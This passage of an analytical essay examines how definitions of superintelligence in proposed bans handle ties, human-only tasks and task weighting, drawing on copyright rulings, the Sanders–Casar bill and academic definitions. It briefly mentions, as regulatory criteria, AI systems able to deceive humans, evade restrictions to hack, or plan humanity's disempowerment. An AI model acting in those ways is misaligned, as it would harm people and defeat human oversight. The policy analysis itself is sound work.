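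Thaler sued and lost, and a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the decision in March 2025. The Copyright Act doesn't define "author", so Millett (2025), in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, looked at how the rest of the Act describes authors and machines. Machines appear only as tools. A copyright belongs to the author as soon as the work exists, so authors must be able to own property. It normally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years. Authors also have nationalities, sign documents, and can leave a widow or children who inherit some of their rights, and joint authors intend to combine their contributions.

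Millett accepted that no single item on this list is essential. Many authors have no children, and married women in nineteenth-century America wrote books that qualified for copyright even though the law didn't let them own the copyright. She argued that the Act as a whole makes sense only if authors are human. The Copyright Office had adopted the human-author rule in 1973, three years before Congress passed the Act, so Congress presumably used "author" in that sense.

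Thaler pointed out that companies can be authors under the Act, because an employer owns what its staff create. Millett replied that, under the Act, an employer is only "considered the author", and that a human must still have made the work. Thaler also argued that he was the author himself, since he had built and used the machine. He raised this too late for the court to consider, so the ruling leaves open whether someone in his position could succeed with that claim.

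This is a convincing interpretation of the Act. But most of the items on the list, such as owning property, having a nationality and giving a valid signature, are legal statuses that the law has not given machines, rather than things machines are unable to do. Legislatures have already given companies some of these statuses. Intention is also on the list, but it is not a legal status. Millett wrote that "Machines lack minds and do not intend anything". Many philosophers would dispute that, at least for future machines, but the ruling would stand without it.

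The court did not consider the quality of the picture. Millett remarked that Data, the android in *Star Trek*, might write worse poetry than ChatGPT although his intelligence is comparable to a human's. She left Congress and the Copyright Office to deal with such machines if they ever exist. Until Congress acts, a machine could equal any human artist and still not be an author under American law.

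On 2 March 2026, the Supreme Court refused without comment to hear Thaler's appeal (Bomboy, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*, 2026). The refusal leaves the appeals court's ruling in place, but it doesn't mean the justices agreed with it.

### Working with AI, and the British exception

Few people want to name a machine as sole author, so the more common question is how much a person must contribute when using AI. The U.S. Copyright Office states in *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025) that copyright covers AI output only where a human has determined enough of the expressive elements. Someone can meet this standard by creatively arranging or modifying the output, or by supplying their own drawing that remains visible in the result, but not by writing prompts alone.

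The Office illustrated the point about prompts by asking an AI for a picture of a cat in a robe. According to the Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2*, the AI chose details the prompt hadn't specified, including the cat's breed, pose and expression, and added an unexplained human hand. The example is persuasive for a short prompt, but less so for someone who rejects two hundred versions until those details are exactly right, though the Office also rejected the argument that such repeated selection earns copyright.

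In Britain, by contrast, a computer-generated work with no human author can have copyright for 50 years under the *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988*. The Act treats the person who made the arrangements for creating the work as its author, which for *A Recent Entrance to Paradise* would presumably be Thaler. So Britain might protect a picture that Americans are free to copy, although the machine wouldn't be its author in either country.

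Even this protection is uncertain. Copyright covers only original works, and British courts now define originality by the author's creative choices and "personal touch", a test that is hard to apply to a work with no human author. In March 2026, the UK government's *Report on copyright and artificial intelligence* proposed abolishing the protection because there was little evidence that anyone used it. If Parliament agrees, people in Britain will no longer be able to own copyright in new pictures of this kind, even though the programs that make them will be no less capable.

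The same report describes a Chinese court that protected an AI-generated image because the user had determined some of its details through prompts. The U.S. Copyright Office would probably have refused to register the image.

### Changing the rule without changing the machine

The philosopher John Searle, in *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995), used the formula "X counts as Y in context C" to describe how institutions create roles like these. A piece of printed paper counts as a twenty-dollar note in the United States because people accept the rules of a monetary system, which examining the paper wouldn't reveal. Similarly, making a picture counts as authorship in American law only if the maker is human, and nothing in the picture shows whether the maker was.

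Changing a rule can also change the skill a task requires. If FIDE let knights move like bishops, players would need to learn a new game, and a program might be better or worse at it. But if FIDE only let programs enter the championship, chess would stay the same, and Stockfish could win the title with the code it runs today. No improvement to Stockfish will make it champion while the current entry rule stays in place.

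When the draughts program Chinook qualified to challenge Marion Tinsley, the American and English draughts associations would not let it play for the human title. Tinsley resigned the title so that he could play Chinook, and the associations created a separate championship between humans and machines. Chinook took that title in 1994, when Tinsley withdrew from their rematch. The associations' decision made a title available to Chinook without improving its play.

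Other roles work the same way. When Austria lowered its voting age from 18 to 16 in 2007, sixteen-year-olds gained the vote without any change in their knowledge of politics. Same-sex couples in the Netherlands became able to marry on 1 April 2001. Machines can't vote or marry anywhere today, but the obstacle is also a legal one, and a legislature could remove it.

Albania came close to giving an AI a public office. In January 2025 the government put an AI assistant called Diella on its website for public services, and in September Prime Minister Edi Rama named it a minister, to oversee public contracts. Opposition politicians called this unconstitutional, and the formal decree made Rama himself responsible for the virtual minister. It is therefore doubtful that Diella legally holds office, and a better language model wouldn't change its legal status.

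These roles involve thinking. A voter compares candidates, and a minister for public contracts has to spot rigged bids. Testers could compare how well people and machines do these tasks, as they could with jurors' work. Marriage is less suited to such a test, because the legal act consists mostly of giving consent, which one person doesn't do better or worse than another.

### Good reasons for keeping machines out

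Someone might object that this treats important safeguards as technicalities. Citizens vote partly because they have to live under the resulting laws, and if machines could vote, a company that could run a million copies of a model could decide an election. A minister should be someone whom voters can remove and courts can punish. Copyright is meant to encourage people to create things that the public can enjoy. Millett noted that machines don't respond to economic incentives, so making them authors would not encourage them to create more.

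These seem like good reasons, and they would apply equally to a machine far better than people at the work. A million copies of a voter would swamp an election even if they all voted wisely. So someone can consistently believe that a machine would choose better governments than any human voter and that it should never have a vote.

Bad rules are no better as evidence of ability. Women could not vote in New Zealand's parliamentary elections until 1893. They could judge candidates just as well before the law changed as after, and the old law was unjust partly because it excluded them despite this ability.

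Some reasons for excluding machines do concern ability. Young children can't vote, partly because they would choose badly, and a country might bar AI from deciding court cases because it makes too many mistakes. Testers should then measure the mistakes directly, because the ban might remain long after machines improve.

Counting these roles as cognitive tasks would also make a ban on superintelligence easier to escape. Each time a legislature reserved another role for people, it would add a task that machines cannot do. If a country barred AI from voting, marrying and holding office, developers would have three more arguments that their systems fall short of the definition. The legislatures most worried about AI would probably pass the most laws of this kind, and so weaken their own bans.

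## How proposed bans and other definitions handle these tasks

A developer charged under a criminal ban that copied the Future of Life Institute's wording could turn tasks that no machine can win into a complete defence:

1. The law bans only systems that significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks.
2. "Essentially all" allows a small share of exceptions and no more.
3. On more than that share of tasks, no system can significantly outperform all humans, because people already do as well as possible or because the task needs a human.
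4. Therefore no system can meet the definition.
5. Therefore the law does not apply to this system, or to any other.

The conclusion follows if the first three steps are true. American judges would resist it, because they try not to interpret a law so that it has no effect. They might decide that noughts and crosses is too small to be a task, or that jury service isn't a cognitive one. But in criminal cases they also follow the rule of lenity, which resolves serious doubts about a law's meaning in the defendant's favour. The drafter of a ban that carries prison sentences would therefore be unwise to rely on a judge's common sense.

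A drafter can avoid the problem by rewording the first step. The bills and definitions below accept a tie, require success on fewer tasks, leave some tasks out, or define superintelligence by something other than tasks.

### The Sanders–Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. The summary they published with the announcement defines a system as superintelligent if its capabilities "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks".

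Because this wording accepts a tie, a system passes on any task where it reaches the ceiling, such as by drawing at noughts and crosses. Accepting ties doesn't help with tasks that need a human, but requiring only "a broad range" does, because a system could fail at jury service and condolence letters and still match people across a broad range of other work.

The summary also covers any system that "can easily be modified" to have these capabilities. If a law banned only systems that succeed at essentially all tasks, a developer could make its system legal by training it to fail enough of them, for example by playing noughts and crosses badly or refusing to write poems. Anyone could undo that training later, so the summary's wording would make the system illegal from the start.

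Sanders and Casar's alternative test covers any system able to plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government. A system needs to meet only one of the two tests, so a developer couldn't exempt a system with this ability by proving that it can't testify in court. Nobody can test for the ability directly, so a regulator would have to infer it from tests of hacking, persuasion and long-term planning.

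The text introduced on 23 September may no longer include "match". *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes the first test as covering a system that "beats" human performance in most domains or tasks. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) and *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) both use "exceeds". If the sponsors did remove "match", noughts and crosses is again a task AI cannot win.

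These may just be journalists' shorthand. On the day the sponsors published "match or exceed", their own press release, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, described the same systems as ones that "surpass human intelligence". An earlier Senate bill, introduced by Josh Hawley in 2025 and reproduced by congress.wiki, also suggests that the sponsors kept "match". It would have the government evaluate advanced systems and develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, possibly including nationalisation. Its definition covers AI that can match or exceed human performance across most domains or tasks. Stan's "most domains or tasks" is so close to this that the sponsors probably borrowed Hawley's wording, including "match or exceed".

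Even if the bill does require a system to exceed people, a system can still meet the definition because it only has to do so on "most" tasks. Suppose that, out of 1,000 tasks, machines can only tie people on 300 and are ineligible for another 100. They can still win the other 600, which is most of them. Because the bill has no word like "significantly", any reliable lead counts as a win. The developer's argument would succeed only if at least half of all cognitive tasks were unwinnable.

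### Does it ban today's AI?

Critics of the bill worry instead that it would ban too much. Besides superintelligence itself, the bill would ban systems with any of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which it defines as characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) bases its criticism on this second ban, which doesn't compare AI with people task by task. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any of these characteristics, even inside a company.

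The first of these characteristics is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Reason points out that the sponsors' own press release described today's models as able to automate research to build smarter AI, and to get around restrictions to hack into computers, another capability on the list. It adds that METR recently estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, mostly because the company uses AI in its research. People could argue about whether a doubling is a great acceleration, but the bill also bans automation and sets no minimum for how much.

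The criticism is mostly right about how low this threshold is, although a press release isn't evidence of what a model can do, and a prosecutor would have to prove the capacity in court. Roll Call lists other precursor characteristics, including the capacity to deceive humans. Read literally, that would cover Cepheus, the program that essentially solved a form of poker, because it bluffs.

A court might also find "could lead to" too vague for a criminal law. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a clause that lengthened prison sentences for people with earlier convictions for crimes posing "a serious potential risk" of injury. The justices thought nobody could tell in advance which crimes it covered. Deciding what could lead to superintelligence seems even harder, because no one has built it.

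The "match or exceed" test in the summary could also cover current systems, because it refers to "human cognitive performance" without specifying which humans. The bar is high if the standard is the best person at each task. But some existing models may already pass if the standard is an ordinary adult, since they can write a clear letter, explain a tax form and solve new puzzles in fewer moves than the median successful player. A small change in wording could therefore move the definition from covering no possible system to covering systems that millions of people already use.

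According to Stan, the bill's temporary pause instead applies to systems trained with at least $10^{25}$ computing operations, and ends when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. Researchers estimate that GPT-4, released in 2023, took about twice that much. A developer can count operations before training starts, and the total doesn't depend on whether an AI could serve as a juror. But the threshold measures the computation used in training rather than ability, so as training methods improve, more capable systems will fall below it.

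Casar has since proposed a "skinny bill" that would ban only recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan thinks this is a more important and tractable target for regulation than superintelligence, compute thresholds or harm thresholds. In his view, increasing AI capabilities need not be bad for safety as long as people remain involved at enough points to oversee the work. A process that runs without people could remove that control. A regulator could check for this by looking at who makes decisions in a laboratory, without comparing AI and human scores. But such a law would need to define how much human involvement is enough, and Reason notes that the Sanders–Casar bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and never defines it.

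Narayanan also expects that people will be able to hand over any work they understand well enough to specify as a task, and that humans will do the work between tasks, which is essential but hard to formalise. If so, a system could match people at every task on a regulator's list and still be unable to do a whole job. Any definition based on tasks can therefore overstate a system's abilities as well as understate them.

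### As good as the best, or as good as an educated adult

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, has used the phrase "at or above top human expert level". "At" means that a tie counts, so perfect play at noughts and crosses is enough. "Top human expert" sets the standard for comparison, so a system doesn't pass just by writing better letters than most people. The institute could have avoided the ceiling problem by using this phrase in its Statement.

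The phrase suits tasks such as chess and radiology, but there are no top experts at being a particular widow's friend. But Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025) doesn't rely on performance alone. He argues that the danger comes from combining high intelligence with generality and autonomy, so a program that only predicts protein shapes isn't a concern of this kind, however good it is. He also proposes limiting computing power to $10^{27}$ operations for training a system and $10^{20}$ operations per second for running one. Like the threshold for the Sanders–Casar pause, these limits would apply regardless of what a system could do.

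Dan Hendrycks and 32 co-authors set a much lower threshold in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), which defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency" of a well-educated adult. They used a leading psychological theory of human intelligence to divide ability into ten areas, such as mathematics, working memory and visual processing, and gave each area 10 percent of the total score. GPT-5 scored a little under 60 percent overall and zero for storing long-term memories.

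None of the ten areas includes being a peer of the accused or having lived through a war, so tasks that need a human hardly arise. Speed is one of the areas, so a system can lose marks for doing simple sums slowly. The total can't go above 100 percent. Like the headline score on ARC-AGI-3, it can therefore show that a machine has reached the human level but not that it has gone beyond it.

Hendrycks and colleagues warn against relying on the total score alone, because a system could score 90 percent and still be unable to form new memories, like a person with severe amnesia. Definitions that use "essentially all" have the same problem. Two systems might each fail 5 percent of tasks, but if one fails at children's games and the other can't remember what happened yesterday, only the first is close to superintelligence.

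The paper defines superintelligence separately, using Bostrom's 2014 wording, under which a system must greatly exceed people in virtually all domains of interest. Accepting a tie solves the problem for AGI because AGI is supposed to be about as capable as a person. Many writers want "superintelligence" to mean something more, but a system could satisfy a definition that accepts ties everywhere by only equalling the best person at each task.

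(Such a system might still be very dangerous, since no single person equals the best at every task. For the purposes of a ban, it may not matter that "superintelligence" is a slightly grand name for it.)

### Twice the gap between people

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the AI 2027 scenario, distinguishes matching top human experts from superintelligence. One of its milestones is an AI at least as good as those experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, so a tie is enough. A superintelligence must exceed the best human by twice the gap between the best human and the median professional, again at virtually all cognitive tasks.

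If $h$ is the best human score and $p$ the median professional's, the AI needs

$$s - h \geq 2(h - p).$$

This works well for chess. If the median professional is rated about 2500, Carlsen's 2804 is 304 points higher, and a superintelligent player would need to be twice that far above Carlsen, at $2804 + 608 = 3412$. The best programs, at about 3800 or 3900, would pass even if the human and computer scales were a few hundred points apart.

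Under this rule, a machine also meets the requirement for noughts and crosses if it only draws. Every competent adult can play the game perfectly, so $h = p$ and the required margin is $2 \times 0 = 0$. The AI Futures Project may not have intended this, but its definition requires no margin at tasks where everyone has reached the ceiling.

It doesn't help where only the best people are near the ceiling. Suppose that Marion Tinsley would have drawn 95 out of 100 games of draughts against a perfect player and lost the other five. He would have scored 0.475 points per game, which puts perfect play only

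$$400 \times \log_{10}\left(\frac{0.525}{0.475}\right) \approx 17$$

If a median professional was 100 Elo points weaker than Tinsley, a machine would need to be 200 points stronger than him, and no player could be that much stronger.

For adding columns of numbers, the result depends on the unit of measurement. Suppose the median bookkeeper gets 97 percent of long columns right and the best gets 99.9 percent. In percentage points, the gap is 2.9, and the machine would have to score $99.9 + 5.8 = 105.7$ percent, which is impossible. In error rates, the best bookkeeper makes 30 times fewer mistakes than the median one. Doubling that gap on a ratio scale means making $30^2 = 900$ times fewer mistakes than the best bookkeeper, or about one per 900,000 columns, and an ordinary computer makes far fewer than that.

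So this definition requires someone to choose a scale for each task. That is hardly a problem for a forecast, which needs only a rough idea of the level. In a court case, the developer would ask for percentages and the regulator for error rates, and both requests would be reasonable.

### Leaving tasks out

Yudkowsky's older definition, as described earlier, counts optimal play as enough. His 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, handles the problem differently. They use "superintelligence" for a mind much more capable than any human at almost every kind of prediction and steering problem, at least where there is room to improve substantially on human performance. ("Steering" is their word for choosing actions that bring about a particular result.)

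Under the exception in that definition, a machine has to win by the margin $m$ only on tasks where $c - h \geq m$. This fixes a flaw in the older rule, under which a machine failed if it scored 99.9 on a test where the best person scores 99. The new wording excludes such a test because no machine could lead by 5 points.

The new wording sets no requirement for the tasks it leaves out, so a system that couldn't add two and two could in theory meet the definition. A legal version could require the machine to match people on those tasks. It would also need a rule for cases where nobody knows the human ceiling. If a system only equals the best human negotiators, its developer would claim that there is room for improvement and that the system therefore doesn't meet the definition. The regulator would claim that the best negotiators already get nearly everything there is to get. Neither could prove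 their claim, just as Go professionals in 2015 couldn't have proved how much better Go could be played.

The exception also doesn't clearly cover tasks that need a human. A condolence letter to a widow could usually be much better, but only if the right person writes it. The two authors could reply that comforting her as her husband's friend isn't a problem of prediction or steering. Limiting the definition to those two abilities excludes roles and relationships fairly naturally, since having a role is different from predicting or achieving anything.

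In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Judah Goldfeder, Yann LeCun and two colleagues propose to count only tasks that matter. They argue that AGI is a poor goal because people aren't general either, since evolution made us good at a limited set of things. They suggest aiming instead for an intelligence that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that people can do, and can also do useful things people can't.

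Limiting the definition to important tasks excludes noughts and crosses and most of the other trivial tasks a developer might list. It doesn't exclude jury service or testimony, which are very important, and it doesn't settle whether being done by a human counts as part of those tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues were proposing a goal for researchers, who can keep working while they disagree about which tasks are important, but a law would need to list them. That list would probably include AI research, weapons design and hacking, and would look a lot like the Sanders–Casar list of precursor characteristics.

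"Can learn to" is also a looser requirement than "can". It would cover a system that has never seen a contract but could surpass the best lawyers after a week of study. That seems sensible for a ban, because a regulator who waited for the system to finish studying might act too late.

The following table applies six wordings to five tasks. "Skill only" means a machine can meet the standard if the task is just to weigh evidence, report events or paint well, but not if the task also requires a juror's standing, a witness's oath or a human painter. The last row is the definition of HLMI used in the surveys of AI researchers, under which respondents are to ignore intrinsic advantages of being human.

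| Wording | Noughts and crosses | Adding a long column | Serving as a juror | Eyewitness testimony | Painting valued as human work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement: "significantly outperform" | No | Depends on the margin | Skill only | Skill only | Skill only |
| Sanders and Casar's summary: "match or exceed" | Yes | Yes | Skill only | Skill only | Skill only |
| AI Futures Project: twice the human gap | Yes, with a draw | Depends on the scale | Skill only | Skill only | Skill only |
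| Yudkowsky and Soares: where there is room to improve | Left out | Yes, or left out | Skill only | Skill only | Skill only |
| Goldfeder and colleagues: important tasks | Left out | Yes | Skill only | Skill only | Skill only, or left out |
| HLMI: "better and more cheaply" | Only if speed counts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Changing the comparison or the margin affects only the first two columns. For the other three, a drafter has to either exclude the human part of the task explicitly, as the surveys do, or allow enough exceptions that it doesn't matter, as Sanders and Casar do.

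### Dean Ball's objection

Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the White House in 2025, objected more generally that any version of the Statement on Superintelligence specific enough to work as policy would be unattractive to sign. It is much easier to agree that nobody should build superintelligence before it is safe than to agree on who would decide that it is safe, who would inspect the data centres, and what would happen to a country that refused.

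In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that nobody should be allowed to own more than about eight of the most advanced AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. This rule is much clearer than "essentially all cognitive tasks", and inspectors could enforce it by counting chips. But it seems unlikely that Steve Bannon, Susan Rice and 71,000 others would all sign it.

The reply is that a statement of aims need not be as precise as a statute. People who campaigned against drunk driving didn't have to specify a blood alcohol level. Legislators chose one later, and most American states now use 0.08 percent. That limit is measurable and serves the campaign's purpose well enough, even though it doesn't define drunkenness and a driver at 0.07 percent isn't always safe. On this view, the Statement's definition only has to convey what kind of system the signatories fear, and readers understand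 that the signatories don't mean a machine that is unbeatable at noughts and crosses.

This seems a good answer to the worry about definitions. A lawyer can exploit loose wording in a statute, but no one gains anything by exploiting it in an open letter. The answer is weaker against Ball's point about support, because people who sign to endorse an aim can still reject every practical way of achieving it. The number of signatures is therefore little evidence of how many people would accept the inspections.

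The Sanders–Casar bill, which puts a ban into legislative language, has divided people who worry about the same risks. Cappelletti reports that employees of leading AI companies endorsed it, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, did not endorse it. He told Roll Call that the sponsors deserved credit but that a "more measured approach" was necessary. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and one of Hendrycks's co-authors, supports a new AI agency and is open to a temporary pause, perhaps of several years. But in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), he opposed the bill on the day the sponsors announced it, because the ban would be permanent and wouldn't bind other countries.

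## What the cases share, and how much the exceptions add up to

A perfect machine fails the Statement's test at noughts and crosses because it can only draw, and at jury service because no court will let it serve. Counting ties as success fixes only the first failure. Human-ceiling tasks therefore stop a machine from meeting a definition that requires it to "outperform" humans, but not one that requires it to "match or exceed" them. Human-origin tasks can stop it from meeting either definition.

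Three things can prevent a machine from succeeding at a human-origin task. One is taste, as with diners who want a human waiter. Another is a fact about who lived through something, as with the pedestrian at the junction or the woman who walked to Chad. The third is a rule, such as the one that keeps Stockfish out of the world chess championship. Tastes and rules can change, but facts about who lived through something can't. Some tasks involve more than one of these obstacles. The widow values the condolence letter partly because she prefers a human writer and partly because this writer knew her husband for forty years.

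### Keeping the output fixed

One way to test whether a machine lacks ability is to keep its output the same and change only the label, its producer's history or the rules. If the verdict changes, the gap was not in cognitive performance. Readers rated the same poem lower when they thought ChatGPT had written it, so the label caused that part of the gap. If two people gave word-for-word identical accounts of a crash, a court would accept only the eyewitness's. If FIDE admitted programs, Stockfish could win the title with the moves it plays today. By contrast, a wrong total is still wrong if it is attributed to a bookkeeper.

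A similar test for the jury member clause was hard to apply to prejudice, because a patient's distrust of machines isn't an intrinsic human advantage. That problem doesn't arise here, because the patient's distrust, fair or not, doesn't mean the machine lacks ability.

Cheating is a more serious problem for the test. Suppose two students hand in identical exam papers, but one of them copied every answer. The papers differ only in how they were produced, yet the teacher is right to conclude that the student who copied knows less. A single output can come from skill, luck or somebody else's help, so "output" has to mean everything a performer would produce across the full range of questions, under the same conditions. By that measure the two students differ, because the one who copied would do badly if tested alone. With that correction, two performers with the same output have the same ability,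 at least for definitions that judge systems by performance and ignore how they work inside.

Someone could reply, as Dutton would, that for some tasks the origin is part of the task. The economist Philip Trammell gives the example of a concert in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). A concert partly consists of people performing, so robots wouldn't be giving one, however well they played. If this is right, we can't replace the musicians with robots and still have the same event.

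The reply seems right about concerts. But the robot falls short there because it isn't human, and the worst violinist is as human as the best. People have this advantage regardless of how well they think or play, so it is strange to count it as cognitive performance. The same applies to having been at the junction, since even the least observant pedestrian there has that advantage.

Sympathy is harder to classify because a machine that feels nothing lacks an internal state rather than a label, a biography or a rule. Under Bostrom's definitions, that matters only if it makes the machine perform worse, so anyone drafting a definition who thinks feeling is part of comforting someone would have to say so.

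### A list of 1,000 tasks

The fixed-output test is an argument for excluding human-origin tasks from a definition. The Statement doesn't exclude them, so the question is whether "essentially all" is loose enough to allow both these and the human-ceiling tasks as exceptions.

In an invented example, an official list of 1,000 cognitive tasks includes 300 on which the best people are already at the ceiling and another 50 human-origin tasks that no machine can win or even tie. A perfect system, which does as well as any machine could on every task, clearly beats people at the other 650.

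| Wording | Tasks that count | Tasks the system passes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outperform | 1,000 | 650 | 65% |
| Match or exceed | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |
| Match or exceed, leaving out human-origin tasks | 950 | 950 | 100% |
| Outperform, leaving out both kinds of task | 650 | 650 | 100% |

The same system scores from 65 to 100 percent, depending on how the definition is worded. If a court decided that "essentially all" means at least 95 percent, the system would barely pass under "match or exceed" and fall 300 tasks short under "outperform". If the court chose 99 percent, the system would fail under both wordings unless the definition had an exception clause.

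Nobody has counted the real numbers, and they depend heavily on where the list comes from. Most of what people do with their minds in a day is easy, such as reading a shop sign, recognising a neighbour or counting out change, so on a list drawn from an ordinary day, far more than 300 tasks in 1,000 might be at or near the ceiling. A list drawn from professional work would have fewer, since there is a lot of room to improve on how people design drugs or predict which companies will fail.

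### How finely to divide the tasks

The list above might include "adding two-digit numbers" as one of its 300 human-ceiling tasks. There are 90 two-digit numbers, so there are $90 \times 90 = 8{,}100$ such sums. A developer's lawyer could argue that 47 + 38 and 62 + 19 are different tasks, since someone could get one right and the other wrong. Counting each sum separately makes the list 9,099 tasks long, and the share on which the perfect system outperforms people falls to

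$$\frac{650}{9{,}099} \approx 7\%.$$

The regulator could do the same with a task that machines win. If "writing computer programs" became 10,000 tasks, one for each kind of program, the original list would grow to 10,999 tasks and the system would outperform people on 10,649 of them, or 97 percent. In both cases the system's abilities are unchanged.

Grouping tasks into jobs also changes the count. Imas, the economist behind the experiment with art prints, gave an example in a June 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Suppose machines can do everything in a doctor's job, including the paperwork, but patients will pay more for a human to deliver the diagnosis and support them. Imas would then count the whole job as one that depends on a human. If only one of the job's ten tasks depends on a human, a count by task would credit machines with nine tenths of the work, while a count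 by job would credit them with none.

Suppose the 1,000 tasks make up 100 jobs with ten tasks each. If all 50 human-origin tasks belong to five jobs, such as priest and juror, a perfect machine can match people at the other 95 jobs. If they are spread over 50 jobs, one in each, it can match people at only 50. Under a definition that exempts one task in ten within each job, as the Forecasting Research Institute's does, the machine would pass all 100 jobs if the human-origin tasks were spread out, but still only 95 if they were concentrated in five jobs.

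A legislature can't easily settle this by using an official list. The United States government's O*NET database lists jobs and the tasks they involve, but Imas complained in the same interview that it is rarely updated and of very low quality.

### Giving simple tasks more weight

Some weighting would stop trivial subdivisions from swamping the list. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter proposed a mathematical one. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment here is anything that responds to an agent's actions with observations and rewards, so it could be a game of chess or a maze. The intelligence of an agent $\pi$ is

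$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}.$$

$E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward has a fixed upper limit. $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the agent's expected total reward in environment $\mu$. $K(\mu)$ is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so one with a 10-bit description counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit description.

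The weighting expresses Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. An intelligent person asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same numbers and gives 58. Legg and Hutter wanted agents that reason this way to do well on average, and they also wanted to reward breadth. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, gets a very low score because it can only play chess. A basic program that learns which actions have worked before scores higher.

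Human-origin tasks don't arise under this measure, because the reward depends only on what the agent does. Two agents with the same outputs must get the same score, whoever they are, so the formula in effect has the fixed-output test built in.

Human-ceiling tasks may be a bigger problem, because very simple environments probably leave little room to do better than a person. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent chooses "up" or "down" and gets a reward whenever its choice differs from the one before. A person would soon learn to alternate, and after that no agent could do better. The available reward also halves at every step, so much of the total depends on the first few choices, which are partly luck for anyone who doesn't know the rule.

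Suppose the best person gets 99 percent of the possible reward in an environment with a 10-bit description and 20 percent in one with a 15-bit description. The simpler environment has $2^5 = 32$ times the weight, so the person's weighted average is

$$\frac{32 \times 0.99 + 1 \times 0.20}{33} \approx 0.966.$$

A machine that got a perfect score in both environments would lead by only 3.4 points, even though it would earn five times the person's reward in the harder one. Without the weights, it would lead by 40.5 points. If each human-ceiling task on the list of 1,000 were three bits simpler than the other tasks, it would count eight times as much as each of them, and the share on which a perfect system outperforms people would fall from 65 to 21 percent.

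Simple tasks can still be hard, however. A short program can state the rules of Go, yet nobody is close to playing it perfectly. Legg and Hutter also describe an extremely complex environment that is easy because it gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. They say explicitly that the weights follow complexity, not difficulty.

The experimental evidence on this is thin. *On the universality of cognitive tests* (Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2013) describes a prototype test in this tradition that researchers gave to people and some standard learning programs. People did not clearly outperform the programs, possibly because the patterns were too simple. The test also lacked noise and social behaviour, and it didn't adapt to the test-taker as its designers had planned. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo conclude that the prototype didn't measure intelligence properly. *Measurements of collective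 machine intelligence* (2013) criticises the weighting for favouring the simplest problems so heavily.

No computer can calculate $K$ exactly, so a regulator would need an approximation. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) builds one by generating random programs in a very small programming language and using them as environments. Short programs come up more often, so simpler environments automatically get more weight. The weights also depend on the choice of language, and a developer and a regulator may prefer different ones. For example, a language designed for handling lists gives more weight to environments made of lists, because it can describe them in short programs, and a language designed for logic does the same for logical puzzles.

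Legg and Veness suggest that a more complex language could imitate the real world, so that each challenge would count according to how likely an agent is to meet it. The challenges people meet most often are mostly ones they already handle well, so this would again give a lot of weight to everyday tasks involving shop signs and small change, even though the weighting seems ideal for a law.

Legg and Hutter designed their measure as an absolute scale of intelligence, and its weights are sensible for that purpose. They weren't trying to define superintelligence or compare machines with the best people.

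### Giving paid work more weight

If tasks were weighted by what people pay for them, noughts and crosses would count for almost nothing. OpenAI's 2018 charter does something like this when it defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Because it uses "outperform", this definition has the same difficulty with ties as the Statement, though "most" makes the difficulty smaller.

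OpenAI no longer relies on this wording much. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) repeats the company's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits everyone but doesn't define AGI. In September 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, and left users to decide whether GPT-6 Astra qualified (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Reaching AGI once had consequences under OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, but Brockman said the term no longer triggers anything in a contract and is now a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*).

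A law would need a firmer standard. Economic value is an unstable one, though it looks measurable, because a machine that gets better at a kind of work usually makes that work cheaper, which reduces how much the work counts.

Suppose people spend 100 a year, with 10 going on work they value because a human does it and 90 on everything else. Suppose also that machines outperform people at everything else, but not at the human-valued work. By value, they outperform people at 90 percent of all work, which is clearly "most". Then better machines cut the price of everything else by 90 percent, while people go on buying the same quantities. Spending on it falls from 90 to 9, and the share of human-valued work rises to

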